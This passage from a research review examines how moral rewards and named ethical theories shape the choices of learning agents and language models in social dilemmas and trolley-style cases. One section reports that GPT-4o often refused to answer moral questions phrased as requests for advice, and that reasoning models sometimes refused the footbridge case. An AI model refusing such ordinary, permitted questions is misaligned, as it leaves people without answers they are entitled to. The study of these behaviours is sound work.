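| Hard override | 57.86 | 56.62 | 69.46 | 31.73 |

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that a small *θ* adds ethical competence with little loss of accuracy. The table supports the claim about accuracy, but it doesn't measure ethical competence. They assume that the override is the most ethical method and treat the similar accuracy at *θ* = 1 as confirmation. On the loan data, however, the accuracies of the override and *θ* = 1 are 10 points apart. On the admissions data they nearly match, but the override identifies twice as many of the positive cases, so the two methods must make different decisions.

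The tests also vary *θ* and do not show how the decisions depend on the weights for the three theories. In the admissions data, those weights might have less effect than their names suggest, because exam results or grades enter the scores for both consequences and principles, so consequentialism and virtue ethics partly reward the same thing. The score for intention comes from the applicant's research experience and statement of purpose, although the action being judged is the university's decision to admit or reject. Giving more weight to "deontology" therefore favours applicants with research experience and a strong statement, whatever the university's intentions.

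## Simulated social dilemmas: which moral rewards produce cooperation

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues looked for a reward that makes one agent behave ethically. When two agents learn by playing against each other, the result also depends on the partner. A designer may also want an outcome, such as cooperation, that neither agent can bring about alone.

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) paired six kinds of learner in three social dilemmas, games in which each player's own interest conflicts with the pair's. The learners differ only in their rewards, so the experiment also serves as a search for moral rewards that lead to cooperation.

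### Three games and six rewards

In each game, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect:

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects on a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | defector 4, cooperator 1 | 2 each |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 each | defector 5, cooperator 2 | 1 each |
| Stag Hunt | 5 each | defector 4, cooperator 1 | 2 each |

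In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player has two reasons to defect: greed, because defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, and fear, because cooperating with a defector earns 1 instead of 2. Greed is the only reason to defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken, where both players get the lowest payoff if neither volunteers. In the Stag Hunt, the only reason is fear. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the other may go after a hare alone.

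The games are iterated, which means that the same two players meet again and again, here for 10,000 rounds. Each learner sees only the two moves of the previous round. The rewards for a round are:

- Selfish: the learner's own payoff
- Utilitarian: the sum of both payoffs
- Deontological: −5 for defecting on an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0
- Virtue-equality: 1 − |*x* − *y*| / (*x* + *y*), where *x* and *y* are the two payoffs
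- Virtue-kindness: 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0
- Virtue-mixed: *β* times the equality reward, plus 1 − *β* for cooperating, with *β* = 0.5 in the main tests

The next table shows what each learner receives in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Deontological learner's values are for the case where the opponent repeats its previous move.

| Learner | Both cooperate | Learner cooperates, opponent defects | Learner defects, opponent cooperates | Both defect |
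|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The Utilitarian, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-mixed learners get more reward for cooperating whatever the opponent does, while the Selfish learner gets more for defecting. The Deontological learner gets more for cooperating if its opponent has cooperated, but the same for either move if its opponent has defected. The Virtue-equality learner does best by matching its opponent's move, and it earns as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

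### Who cooperates and who exploits whom

The learners use Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each move is worth in each situation. They begin by choosing every move at random, and the share of random moves falls steadily to zero by the last round. Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing 100 times and counted the final moves. The figures in the table are percentages of runs, and "the four cooperators" are the Utilitarian, Deontological, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-mixed learners.

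| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the four cooperators | both cooperate: 100 | both cooperate: 100 | both cooperate: 100 |
| Selfish and one of the four | Selfish exploits: 100 | Selfish exploits: 56–57 | Selfish exploits: up to 43 |
| Selfish and Virtue-equality | both defect: 100 | both cooperate: 34 | both cooperate: 45 |
| Two Selfish | both defect: 100 | both cooperate: 21 | both defect: 36 |
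| Two Virtue-equality | both defect: 50 | both defect: 40 | both defect: 48 |

The four cooperators never exploited anyone, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the Selfish learner exploited them every time. The Virtue-equality learner protected itself by defecting too, but it also exploited the four cooperators in 15–20 per cent of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 13 per cent in the Stag Hunt.

Tennant and colleagues also tested the learners against opponents with fixed strategies. When the opponent always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Selfish and Virtue-equality learners also defected, while the Utilitarian, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-mixed learners let it exploit them. The Deontological learner defected in half of the runs, which the researchers explain by saying that it receives no penalty for defecting after its opponent defects. The same explanation should apply when it plays the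 Selfish learner, but it cooperated in every one of those runs. Since its reward is 0 for either move, something other than the norm must have produced the difference.

Defecting in return can lower a player's own payoff. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player facing a constant defector gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The Virtue-equality learner still defected in every run, which made the two players' payoffs equal but left both lower than if it had cooperated.

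These results come from pairs of agents. In the team's follow-up with mixed populations, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), some types of moral agent led selfish agents to cooperate more.

### Rewards or training?

Some of these percentages reflect the training more than the rewards. In the Stag Hunt, the Selfish learner does worse by exploiting a cooperator, since defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 5. It still did so in up to 43 per cent of runs against learners that ended up cooperating, although it learned to cooperate with an opponent that had cooperated from the start. This is probably because a learning opponent plays at random early on, and against random play both moves yield 3 on average. The early rounds therefore give the Selfish learner little reason to prefer either move.

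The Selfish learner also earned less than it could have against tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected in every run. Defecting throughout earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, while cooperating throughout earns 3 in every round. Each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before in the learner's total, so cooperation is worth 30 and defection 22.

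In a version with less exploration, Tennant and colleagues paired learners of the same kind and had them make random moves only 5 per cent of the time. Two Utilitarian learners ended in each of the four possible combinations of moves in about a quarter of the runs, because they settled early on whatever had worked first. The Deontological and Virtue-kindness learners still cooperated. When the researchers trained the Virtue-equality learner for 50,000 rounds instead of 10,000, it stopped exploiting the Utilitarian, Deontological and Virtue-kindness learners altogether. But even with more training, two Virtue-equality learners have no incentive to leave mutual defection, because it already earns them the highest possible reward.

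A designer might want a learner that cooperates with cooperators but doesn't let defectors exploit it. A new calculation suggests that the Virtue-mixed reward can describe one. Against a constant defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 0.4*β* + (1 − *β*) and defecting earns *β*, so defecting is better when *β* is above 0.625. The threshold is the same in the Stag Hunt and 0.7 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. With *β* = 0.8, the learner should match its opponent in all three games and still prefer mutual cooperation, which earns 1, to mutual defection, which earns 0.8.

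The experiments did not produce this behaviour. Tennant and colleagues varied *β* in steps of 0.2 and found that the learner defended itself only when *β* was above 0.8, where it behaved like a pure Virtue-equality learner. The random moves at the start of training may again be responsible, because cooperating with a random opponent earns more than defecting unless *β* is exactly 1. A search over weights can therefore find a reward that favours the right conduct without showing that an agent will learn it.

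### Three measures of a good outcome

Tennant and colleagues judged the pairs by adding up three quantities over all the rounds: the total of both payoffs, the equality of the payoffs, and the lower of the two. For one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are:

| Outcome | Total | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| One exploits the other | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Both defect | 4 | 1 | 2 |

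Pairs drawn from the four cooperators did best on all three measures in every game. The Utilitarian learner therefore had no advantage on the total, even though it was rewarded for maximizing the total. The Virtue-equality learner did worse on equality than the four cooperators because it sometimes exploited them before its training had converged.

If one player is Selfish, the ranking depends on the measure. A Utilitarian partner lets the Selfish learner exploit it, which gives a total payoff of 5 and a minimum of 1. A Virtue-equality partner defects, which lowers the total to 4 but raises the minimum to 2 and makes the payoffs equal. Tennant and colleagues describe mutual defection as a bad social outcome, and it is worse than mutual cooperation. But against an opponent that will defect anyway, being exploited is better than defecting only when measured by the total payoff.

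### The same theory with different payoffs

The Utilitarian learner cooperates because of the numbers in the payoff table. Let *R* be the payoff to each player when both cooperate, *P* the payoff to each when both defect, *T* the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and *S* the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In a single round, a learner that maximises the total should:

- cooperate with a cooperator if 2*R* > *T* + *S*
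- cooperate with a defector if *T* + *S* > 2*P*

Both conditions hold in the Prisoner's Dilemma above (6 against 5, and 5 against 4), the Volunteer's Dilemma (8 against 7, and 7 against 2) and the Stag Hunt (10 against 5, and 5 against 4). In all three games, a utilitarian gets a higher reward for cooperating, whatever the other player does.

If *T* in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 4 to 7, a Utilitarian learner should defect against a cooperator, because that gives a total of 7 + 1 = 8, while mutual cooperation still gives 6. This choice changes once *T* passes 5. Against a defector, the learner should cooperate, because that also gives 8 and mutual defection gives only 4. The best outcome for two Utilitarian learners is for one to exploit the other, and taking turns would not raise the total.

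A selfish player still has the same reasons to defect, although many definitions of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma exclude such payoffs by requiring 2*R* to exceed *T* + *S*. The Deontological and Virtue-kindness rewards do not depend on the payoffs, so they still favour cooperating with a cooperator. The Virtue-equality reward does too, giving 1 for cooperating and 0.25 for defecting. A designer who wants cooperation and can't predict the payoffs has a reason to avoid the Utilitarian reward, but one who wants the largest total has a reason to avoid the other three, which produce 2 fewer points in total per round after the change.

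### Training language models with the same rewards

In work published in 2025, the same team used some of these rewards to fine-tune, or further train, Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters. The prompt described a Prisoner's Dilemma without naming it, called the moves "action1" and "action2", and reported the previous round. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

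The team compared four rewards: the model's own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, a penalty of 3 for defecting on an opponent who had just cooperated, and the model's own payoff combined with that penalty. Each version trained for 1,000 episodes, and the team repeated it with five random seeds. Against tit for tat, the results were:

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | to defect |
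| Sum of payoffs | to cooperate |
| Penalty only | to avoid defecting on a cooperator nearly 100 per cent of the time, and to cooperate in general |
| Own payoff with penalty | to cooperate and defect about equally often, while avoiding defection on a cooperator |

The prompt always asked for the move that would score the most points, so the moral rewards trained the model to act against a selfish reading of its instructions. Other versions were trained on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral one. They partly unlearned defection during training, and in later tests they played much like the models trained on the moral reward alone.

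The team then tested the models on four new games against a random opponent, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". It measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward a model could have earned and the reward it earned. The model trained only on the penalty showed very little moral regret by its own norm in every game. It mostly defected after a defection but almost never after cooperation.

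The model trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated nearly all the time, even where this lowered the sum. In Defective Coordination, mutual defection pays 4 each, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, and any other combination pays nothing. Against a random opponent, defecting gives an expected sum of 4 and cooperating gives 1. The model seems to have learned a habit of cooperating that suited its training game, and did not work out which action gave the higher sum in the new one.

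The new games also included a version of Chicken with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 4 for a lone defector and 1 for the other player, and 0 each for mutual defection. The total is 5 when one player exploits a cooperator and 4 when both cooperate, so a utilitarian should defect against a player who is sure to cooperate. In the Volunteer's Dilemma of 2023, a utilitarian should cooperate, even though each player's payoffs have the same order in both games. Against an opponent that plays at random, cooperating still gives a higher expected total in the new version (4.5 rather than 2.5), so that test could not show whether the model distinguished between the two games.

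When the team swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared moral and the morally trained models appeared worse, because each kept choosing the word that its training had rewarded. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. When prompts described a Prisoner's Dilemma in ordinary language, such as whether to help a flatmate clean the house, the choices moved closer to random but still leaned in the trained direction. The training therefore carried over to new games, but at least partly as a preference for certain words or positions.

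Supervised examples are an alternative to trial and error. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that computes the best moves for a purely self-interested player and for a morally motivated one, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on those moves. When researchers test language models directly on moral choices, the results still depend on the game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that every model tested cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, where players contribute to a common pot. Part of the difference could come from the scoring, which gave partial credit for partial contributions.

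### From games to dilemmas in words

An and Du (*MoralReason*, 2025) object that the earlier tests were too similar to the training game to prove that a model had learned a moral framework, and that the training rewarded answers regardless of the reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on moral scenarios written in ordinary language. Their dataset contains 680 scenarios, each with two possible actions, and human annotators had disagreed on all of them.

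An and Du had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason through every scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist to decide which action each theory favours. In training, they rewarded Qwen for choosing the same action as Claude under the selected theory and for reasoning in that theory's terms. On scenarios held back from training, the alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

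These figures come from measuring how often the model's choices match each theory, then converting the three rates into scores that add up to 1, so they are not shares of decisions. A setting called the temperature controls how much small differences count. For example, if the model matched utilitarianism at a rate of 0.6 and the other two theories at 0.5, its utilitarian score would be 0.36 at a temperature of 1 and 0.58 at a temperature of 0.1.

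The labels also favour the first action, in 74.7 per cent of the test scenarios under deontology and 71.5 per cent under virtue ethics. A model that always chose the first action would therefore agree with either theory in most cases without any moral reasoning. The new scenarios are a harder test than another payoff table, but they measure agreement with Claude's account of each theory, and a different labeller might have chosen other actions.

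### Can a reward make an agent a deontologist?

A critic can object that these rewards only imitate deontology and virtue, because the Deontological and Virtue-kindness learners both maximise a total, as the Utilitarian learner does. A deontologist refuses to break a promise because breaking it is wrong, while the Deontological learner is avoiding a loss of 5 points. A kind person helps out of concern for somebody, but the Virtue-kindness learner collects 5 points for a move, even when the move helps a player who is exploiting it.

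The difference can affect behaviour. An agent that minimises its total penalty should break its norm once if that prevents it from breaking the norm several times later, which many deontologists would forbid. In these games, a learner can avoid every penalty by always cooperating, so penalties alone never give it a reason to break the norm. But if the reward also includes the agent's own payoff, a large enough payoff can outweigh the penalty. In the language model's game, defecting on a reliable cooperator earns 4 − 3 = 1 under the combined reward, and cooperating earns 3. If the payoff for defecting rose from 4 to 7, defecting would earn 4 and the agent should break the norm.

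Tennant and colleagues reply that they know their agents implement very simplified forms of ethical systems, and they present the work as a starting point for more complex ones. They also point out that they chose norms that promote cooperation, and that agents with other norms, such as punishing defectors, might behave differently. This can be checked on paper. If the Deontological learner also lost 5 points for cooperating with an opponent who had just defected, it could avoid all penalties only by copying the opponent's last move. It would then play tit-for-tat, and the Selfish learner could no longer exploit it round after round.

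The reply is enough if the experiments are about rewards. They show how a particular penalty affects play in a particular game, which is useful to a designer whatever we call the penalty. They do not support the broader conclusion that deontologists are easy to exploit, because one extra norm would change the result. The final moves also cannot show which theory an agent has learned, since four different rewards led to the same conduct when the learners played each other.

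In the abstract of an invited talk, Tennant makes the stronger claim that combining formal definitions with reinforcement learning can create language model agents that "don't just follow rules, but internalize moral goals". The experiment with swapped labels is evidence against this for the small Gemma model, because an agent that had internalised the goal of not exploiting cooperators should have switched words when the labels were swapped.

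## Language models instructed to reason by a named theory

Tennant and colleagues changed a language model's moral choices by training it further. A simpler experiment changes only the instruction. The experimenter gives the model the same dilemma several times, asks it to reason from utilitarianism, from duties or from a list of values, and compares the verdicts. Starting from a chosen verdict and looking for the instruction that produced it is again a search for a theory that gives that verdict.

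Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 27 trolley problems to 14 models from six companies. They told each model that it was an ethics expert guided by one of ten philosophies, including utilitarianism, deontology, egoism, family loyalty and obedience to the law. The model had to say whether it would pull the lever and then explain its answer. The researchers compared the answers with millions of votes from the public. The models came closest to the voters when told to follow altruism, fairness or virtue ethics, and they often made controversial choices when told to prioritize family, legality or self-interest.

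### What happens to the theory inside the model

A reader can trace how each input to a symbolic model affects the verdict, such as the penalty *w* for killing in the trolley case. A language model processes the theory's name as text along with the dilemma, and no single number in the model plays the role of *w*. The model can write an explanation, but it might not describe how the model reached its verdict.

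One prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026) looks like a formula. It gives percentage weights for deontology and utilitarianism and instructs the model to break close cases in favour of the theory with the higher weight. Taken literally, a weight of 51 per cent would settle a close case the same way as one of 99 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent multiplies each theory's scores by its credence in that theory, but this prompt gives the language model no scores to multiply.

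This prompt and the one Ding and colleagues used both ask for the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason that follows the verdict cannot have produced it. Some models reason at length before they answer, but the short explanation they give afterwards may not match that reasoning.

### Does naming a theory make models more accurate?

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models, with between 3 and 123 billion parameters, on four sets of moral questions. They compared four instructions:

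- **Label only:** give a verdict without reasoning.
- **Plain reasoning:** reason first, then give a verdict.
- **Values and theory:** reason from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, then from care ethics, which stresses empathy and responsibility in relationships.
- **First principles:** break the case into basic truths and argue from those.

They chose the third instruction by testing every combination of four value systems and eight ethical theories on two of the models. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, at 62.73 per cent, followed by moral foundations theory (a psychological account of the basic concerns behind moral judgments) with deontology, at 62.33 per cent. The difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation for each pair, which was six or seven points.

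The table gives new averages over the 12 models, calculated from the published accuracies (in per cent):

| Dataset | Label only | Plain reasoning | Values and theory | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralCoT | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS (deontology) | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that, compared with instructing models to give only a label, asking for plain reasoning adds 3.6 points, asking for reasoning with values and a theory adds 3.7, and asking for reasoning from first principles adds 7.3. They present this as evidence that moral structure in the prompt helps, but including values and a theory adds only 0.1 points over plain reasoning. On the ETHICS questions, which concern duties, eight of the 12 models did worse with care ethics than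 with plain reasoning.

The most successful instruction, to reason from first principles, names no moral theory. Its result calls for caution because the printed template includes the correct label and asks for reasoning that supports it. Chakraborty and colleagues write elsewhere that they supplied labels only when preparing training examples, so the template may be a misprint. Accuracies between 54 and 79 per cent also suggest that the models weren't simply copying the label. But if the researchers did use this template in the tests, the gain of 7.3 points is weak evidence of better moral reasoning.

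### What "correct" means

The four datasets use different standards. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model is given a situation and a value and must classify whether the value supports or opposes the action. GPT-4 wrote the labels and people checked them. When the action is diverting a trolley and the value is autonomy, the correct answer is "oppose". This answer concerns only autonomy, so someone who accepts it could still think diverting the trolley is right.

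UniMoral gives a model a description of a person, and the model has to match that person's choice in a dilemma. In one example, a doctor can give an organ to a child or to a renowned scientist. The person described is retired, has several illnesses and values knowledge, and the correct answer is the scientist. For a different person, the correct answer could be the child.

Accuracy measures how often a model gives the verdict that somebody has already chosen as the label. Selecting the best of 32 combinations by accuracy is therefore a backward search for instructions that produce those verdicts. It found the wording that brought two models closest to these labels, and another set of labels could favour another theory.

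### Letting the model select the theory

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for applying the same framework to every dilemma. They give the model a list of 37 moral grounds, including ethical theories, value systems and ways of handling uncertainty. The model selects the grounds that seem relevant, then reasons from them to an answer.

The study tested three small models on three datasets. The main one, MCLASH, contains 1,852 situations in six languages and 9,260 descriptions of characters. The model has to classify an action as acceptable, unacceptable or ambiguous from the character's perspective. An answer is correct if it is faithful to the character's values, regardless of how the model or the reader would judge them.

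The scores below are macro-F1 averages on a scale from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 gives each kind of answer equal weight, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common one.

| Model | No grounds | Selected grounds | Selected grounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.28 | 56.09 | 59.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.22 | 54.76 | 58.24 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.08 | 50.62 | 54.71 |

Without training, the grounds helped one model slightly and made the other two worse. The training used examples of the model's own reasoning that had reached the correct answer. Much of the later gain came from this training rather than from the theories. On MCLASH, Qwen3-4B scored 58.81 before training, 61.37 after training without the grounds, and 62.80 after training with them.

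The effect was weak partly because the models did not use many of the grounds they had selected. The question in one case was whether to punish a fire chief who had let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had cut down. The character valued strict public ethics but also forgiveness for honest mistakes. Qwen3-4B selected ten grounds, mentioned only two, both in favour of punishment, and answered yes instead of "ambiguous". In a check of 20 cases per language, the untrained model used 52 per cent of its selected grounds in English, 42 per cent in Hindi and 32 per cent in Chinese. Training raised these figures to 61, 52 and 37 per cent.

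The choice of grounds still made some difference. In Korean, Hindi and Malay, the trained model averaged 57.9 with grounds the untrained model had selected, 55.9 with random grounds and 56.3 with none. The last figure was calculated for this report by averaging the published scores.

Lee and colleagues also report which grounds helped most. In English, the largest gains came with probabilistic moral uncertainty (9.6 points) and first-principles reasoning (9.0). In Spanish, the largest gain came with authority based on relationships (11.8), while contractarianism, which bases duties on mutual agreement, did well in Korean and Chinese. The researchers connect these results with each culture's values. By their description, however, the figure for each ground covers the cases where the model selected it, and compares answers given with all the selected grounds to answers given with none. The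 other selected grounds could therefore have produced part of the gain.

### What is right, what people do and what the model does

A change in the question can move the verdict a long way even when nobody names a theory. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents a witness to a crime with three possible questions:

- Is it right to report it?
- Do people report it?
- Do you report it?

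The crime is fraud, burglary or assault, at one of four levels of severity. The person responsible has one of four relationships to the witness, ranging from stranger to family member. With 27 variations of each combination, there are 3 × 4 × 4 × 27 = 1,296 prompts. The researchers gave them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

On average, the models answered yes more than 90 per cent of the time when asked what is right or what they would do, but only about half the time when asked what people do. Severe crimes made reporting more likely and close relationships made it less likely, especially in the predictions about people. When the burglar was the witness's best friend, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting was right, citing justice, but that people do not report, citing loyalty.

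The first two answers are compatible, although the researchers call this an inconsistency. Someone can believe that reporting a friend is right and that most people would keep quiet. The more surprising result is how closely the models' answers about what they would do match their answers about what is right. An experimenter who asks a model what it would do may learn little beyond its answer about what is right.

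That pattern did not hold in two of four further tests on versions of the open model OLMo, where the share of yes answers was about 0.8 for questions about what is right, 0.1 for what people do, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for what the model would do. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the main experiment ran each prompt once or three times, so it is unclear how much of the variation is due to chance.

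### How many flips come from wording or chance?

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows how the wording of a prompt can make models appear to differ in moral theory. An earlier study had found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. Himmelreich tested four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o often refused to answer because the question asked for advice ("Should I...?"). When the question was reworded, for example as "Is it morally permissible...?", all four models mostly gave the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem. Results were less uniform in the footbridge case, where reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian but often refused or gave other answers.

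The switch case is a poor test of a utilitarian instruction. If a model already diverts the trolley every time, the instruction cannot make it do so more often. An instruction to follow duties could still change the verdict.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model changes its verdict on who is at fault in a conflict. Changing how the question was asked flipped roughly 22 to 28 per cent of verdicts, compared with an average of 12.4 per cent for changes to the content. Reasoning models were not much steadier. On a sample of differently worded questions, they changed their verdicts 17.2 per cent of the time for o3-mini, 18.3 for Claude with extended thinking, 18.7 for DeepSeek R1 and 22.9 for QwQ-32B.

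Chance adds to these figures because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Suppose it answers yes with probability *p* under one instruction and *q* under another. If the experimenter asks once under each, the probability that the answers differ is:

- *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If a model gives a particular verdict with probability 0.8 under each of two instructions, changing the instruction has no effect, but the answers still differ 32 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three answers under each instruction lowers this to about 19 per cent. Ding and colleagues collected 3,780 decisions, one for each combination of model, dilemma and framing. Their data can show broad differences between framings, but a single changed verdict could be due to chance.

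It is hard to find a published study that counts how many verdicts flip when only the named theory changes, with controls for wording and chance. Such a study would have to repeat identical prompts, paraphrase each theory's instruction and reverse the order of the options. If switching between two descriptions of utilitarianism flipped 20 per cent of verdicts, and switching from utilitarianism to deontology flipped 22 per cent, we would learn almost nothing about the effect of the theories.

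In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) added distracting stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories to 1,000 moral cases. These additions changed how many moral features the eight models listed, but the features' overall meaning stayed similar. This is encouraging, although a model can notice the same features and still reach a different verdict.

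The results of all these studies may not carry over to the stronger models that companies have since released. Chakraborty and colleagues used systems such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and Ding and colleagues mostly tested models that were current in mid-2025.

### Applying a theory or writing in its style

When an instruction to reason by a named theory changes a model's response, the model may have worked out what the theory implies and given that verdict. Or it may have reached the verdict it would have reached anyway and used the instruction only to choose a style of justification.

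The best evidence for the first reading comes from Xu and Sun's *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026). They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to apply Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on both theories, giving credit for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it, but not for merely naming the theory. Instructions that named or defined one theory raised its score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point.

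The instructions clearly altered the reasons, but Xu and Sun did not measure whether they altered the verdicts. The two theories often agree. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend. A model could therefore score highly for its different reasons without changing its verdict.

Xu and Sun also tried a more direct method called activation steering, which adds a set of numbers to the model's internal state as it writes. They built one set from instructions to be Kantian and another from instructions to be utilitarian. Both sets moved the two scores in much the same way, and sometimes produced identical answers. The sets mostly shared a general request to apply some ethical framework. The written instructions did separate the theories, but the steering result shows why an experimenter should compare a theory with its rival as well as with a prompt that names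 no theory.

The sample answers from Chakraborty and colleagues fit the second reading. Their paper prints six cases from UniMoral, each with an answer under each of the four instructions. In every case, all four printed answers favour the same option, although the captions describe some of them as errors. Only one of the six answers given under the care ethics instruction argues from care ethics, while the others appeal to duty, consequences or a mixture of theories. These examples show that a model can change its justification without changing its verdict, but six chosen cases cannot establish how often this happens.

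The same researchers also showed that models can argue for a verdict they are given. To prepare training examples, they gave large models the correct label and asked for reasoning from a framework that would support it. A fluent argument from a theory is therefore weak evidence that the theory produced the verdict.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares quick answers with longer reasoning in five families of models and asks each model which theory it used. Longer reasoning flipped 9 per cent of verdicts for Qwen3.5-397B, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1 per cent for Claude and Gemini. In every family, the theory label changed more often than the verdict, and for GPT-5.5 it changed 11 per cent of the time. This also favours the second reading, but only slightly, because a theory label can change in more ways than a yes-or-no verdict.

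A model may also apply a theory without endorsing the result. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) classifies 31 answers to trolley problems. One answer describes diverting the trolley as justifiable from "a utilitarian perspective" but contains no choice between the options. The researchers sensibly recorded no verdict. A prompt that allows only yes or no would hide the difference between reporting a theory's verdict and adopting it.

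Better evidence would come from changing facts that matter to one theory and not to another. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built 400 suitable test items from causal diagrams. In some, a harm is a means to a good result, and in others it is a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude-2, both now old, rated actions as less permissible when the harm was a means, without being told to apply a theory. The test would be whether telling a model to apply a named theory changes how much this difference affects its ratings.

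Suppose an action kills one person and saves five, and the death is a side effect. A model that applies the named theory should respond to changes as follows:

| Change to the prompt | Told to apply utilitarianism | Told to apply double effect |
|---|---|---|
| The death becomes a means | still permitted | becomes forbidden |
| The action saves nobody | becomes forbidden | becomes forbidden |
| The prompt adds an irrelevant detail | still permitted | still permitted |
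| The instruction describes the same theory in other words | still permitted | still permitted |

A model that changes only its style would give much the same verdicts in both columns. Cases where a theory has an unpopular implication would be especially informative. For instance, HERA's utilitarian principle requires the care robot to lie to Mr Smith, while the principle of double effect forbids it. HERA could calculate the expected verdicts for new cases, so the experimenter would not need another language model to decide what each theory implies.

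Experimenters need a separate test to find out whether a model's written reasoning produces its verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) includes a useful comparison between models reasoning before they decide and deciding before they reason. If the order hardly affected the verdicts, the written reasoning would probably have little influence on them. An experimenter could also replace the model's reasoning with an argument for the opposite conclusion before it gives its answer. If the verdict stayed the same, that would be evidence that the reasoning didn't produce it. If the verdict changed, that would show only that the model responds to the argument it is given, and the experimenter would still have to check whether the model can derive the right argument from the theory.

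## Does a theory gain support by giving the desired verdict?

Ten of the 13 rankings of Hal's values give the verdict that he should leave Carla's insulin alone. Even if someone is sure of that verdict and counts agreement with it as evidence, as physicists count a correct prediction, it can't support any one of the ten over the others. Different ethical theories can also give the same verdict, and checking more cases does not always show which one is better supported.

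### Copying a theory's verdicts

To consequentialize a theory is to rank outcomes so that an agent who always brings about the highest-ranked one does what the theory requires. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown quotes the philosopher James Dreier's recipe for doing this, which is to count whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory as consequences of the act.

Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example about promises. If Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl will break theirs, but if he breaks it, they will keep theirs. Most people think Abe should keep his promise. Under a theory that counts only broken promises, he should break it, because one broken promise is better than two.

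A ranking can give the usual verdict if it takes account of whose promise it is. Let a broken promise cost *p* if it is the agent's own and 1 if it is somebody else's:

- keeping the promise costs 2
- breaking it costs *p*

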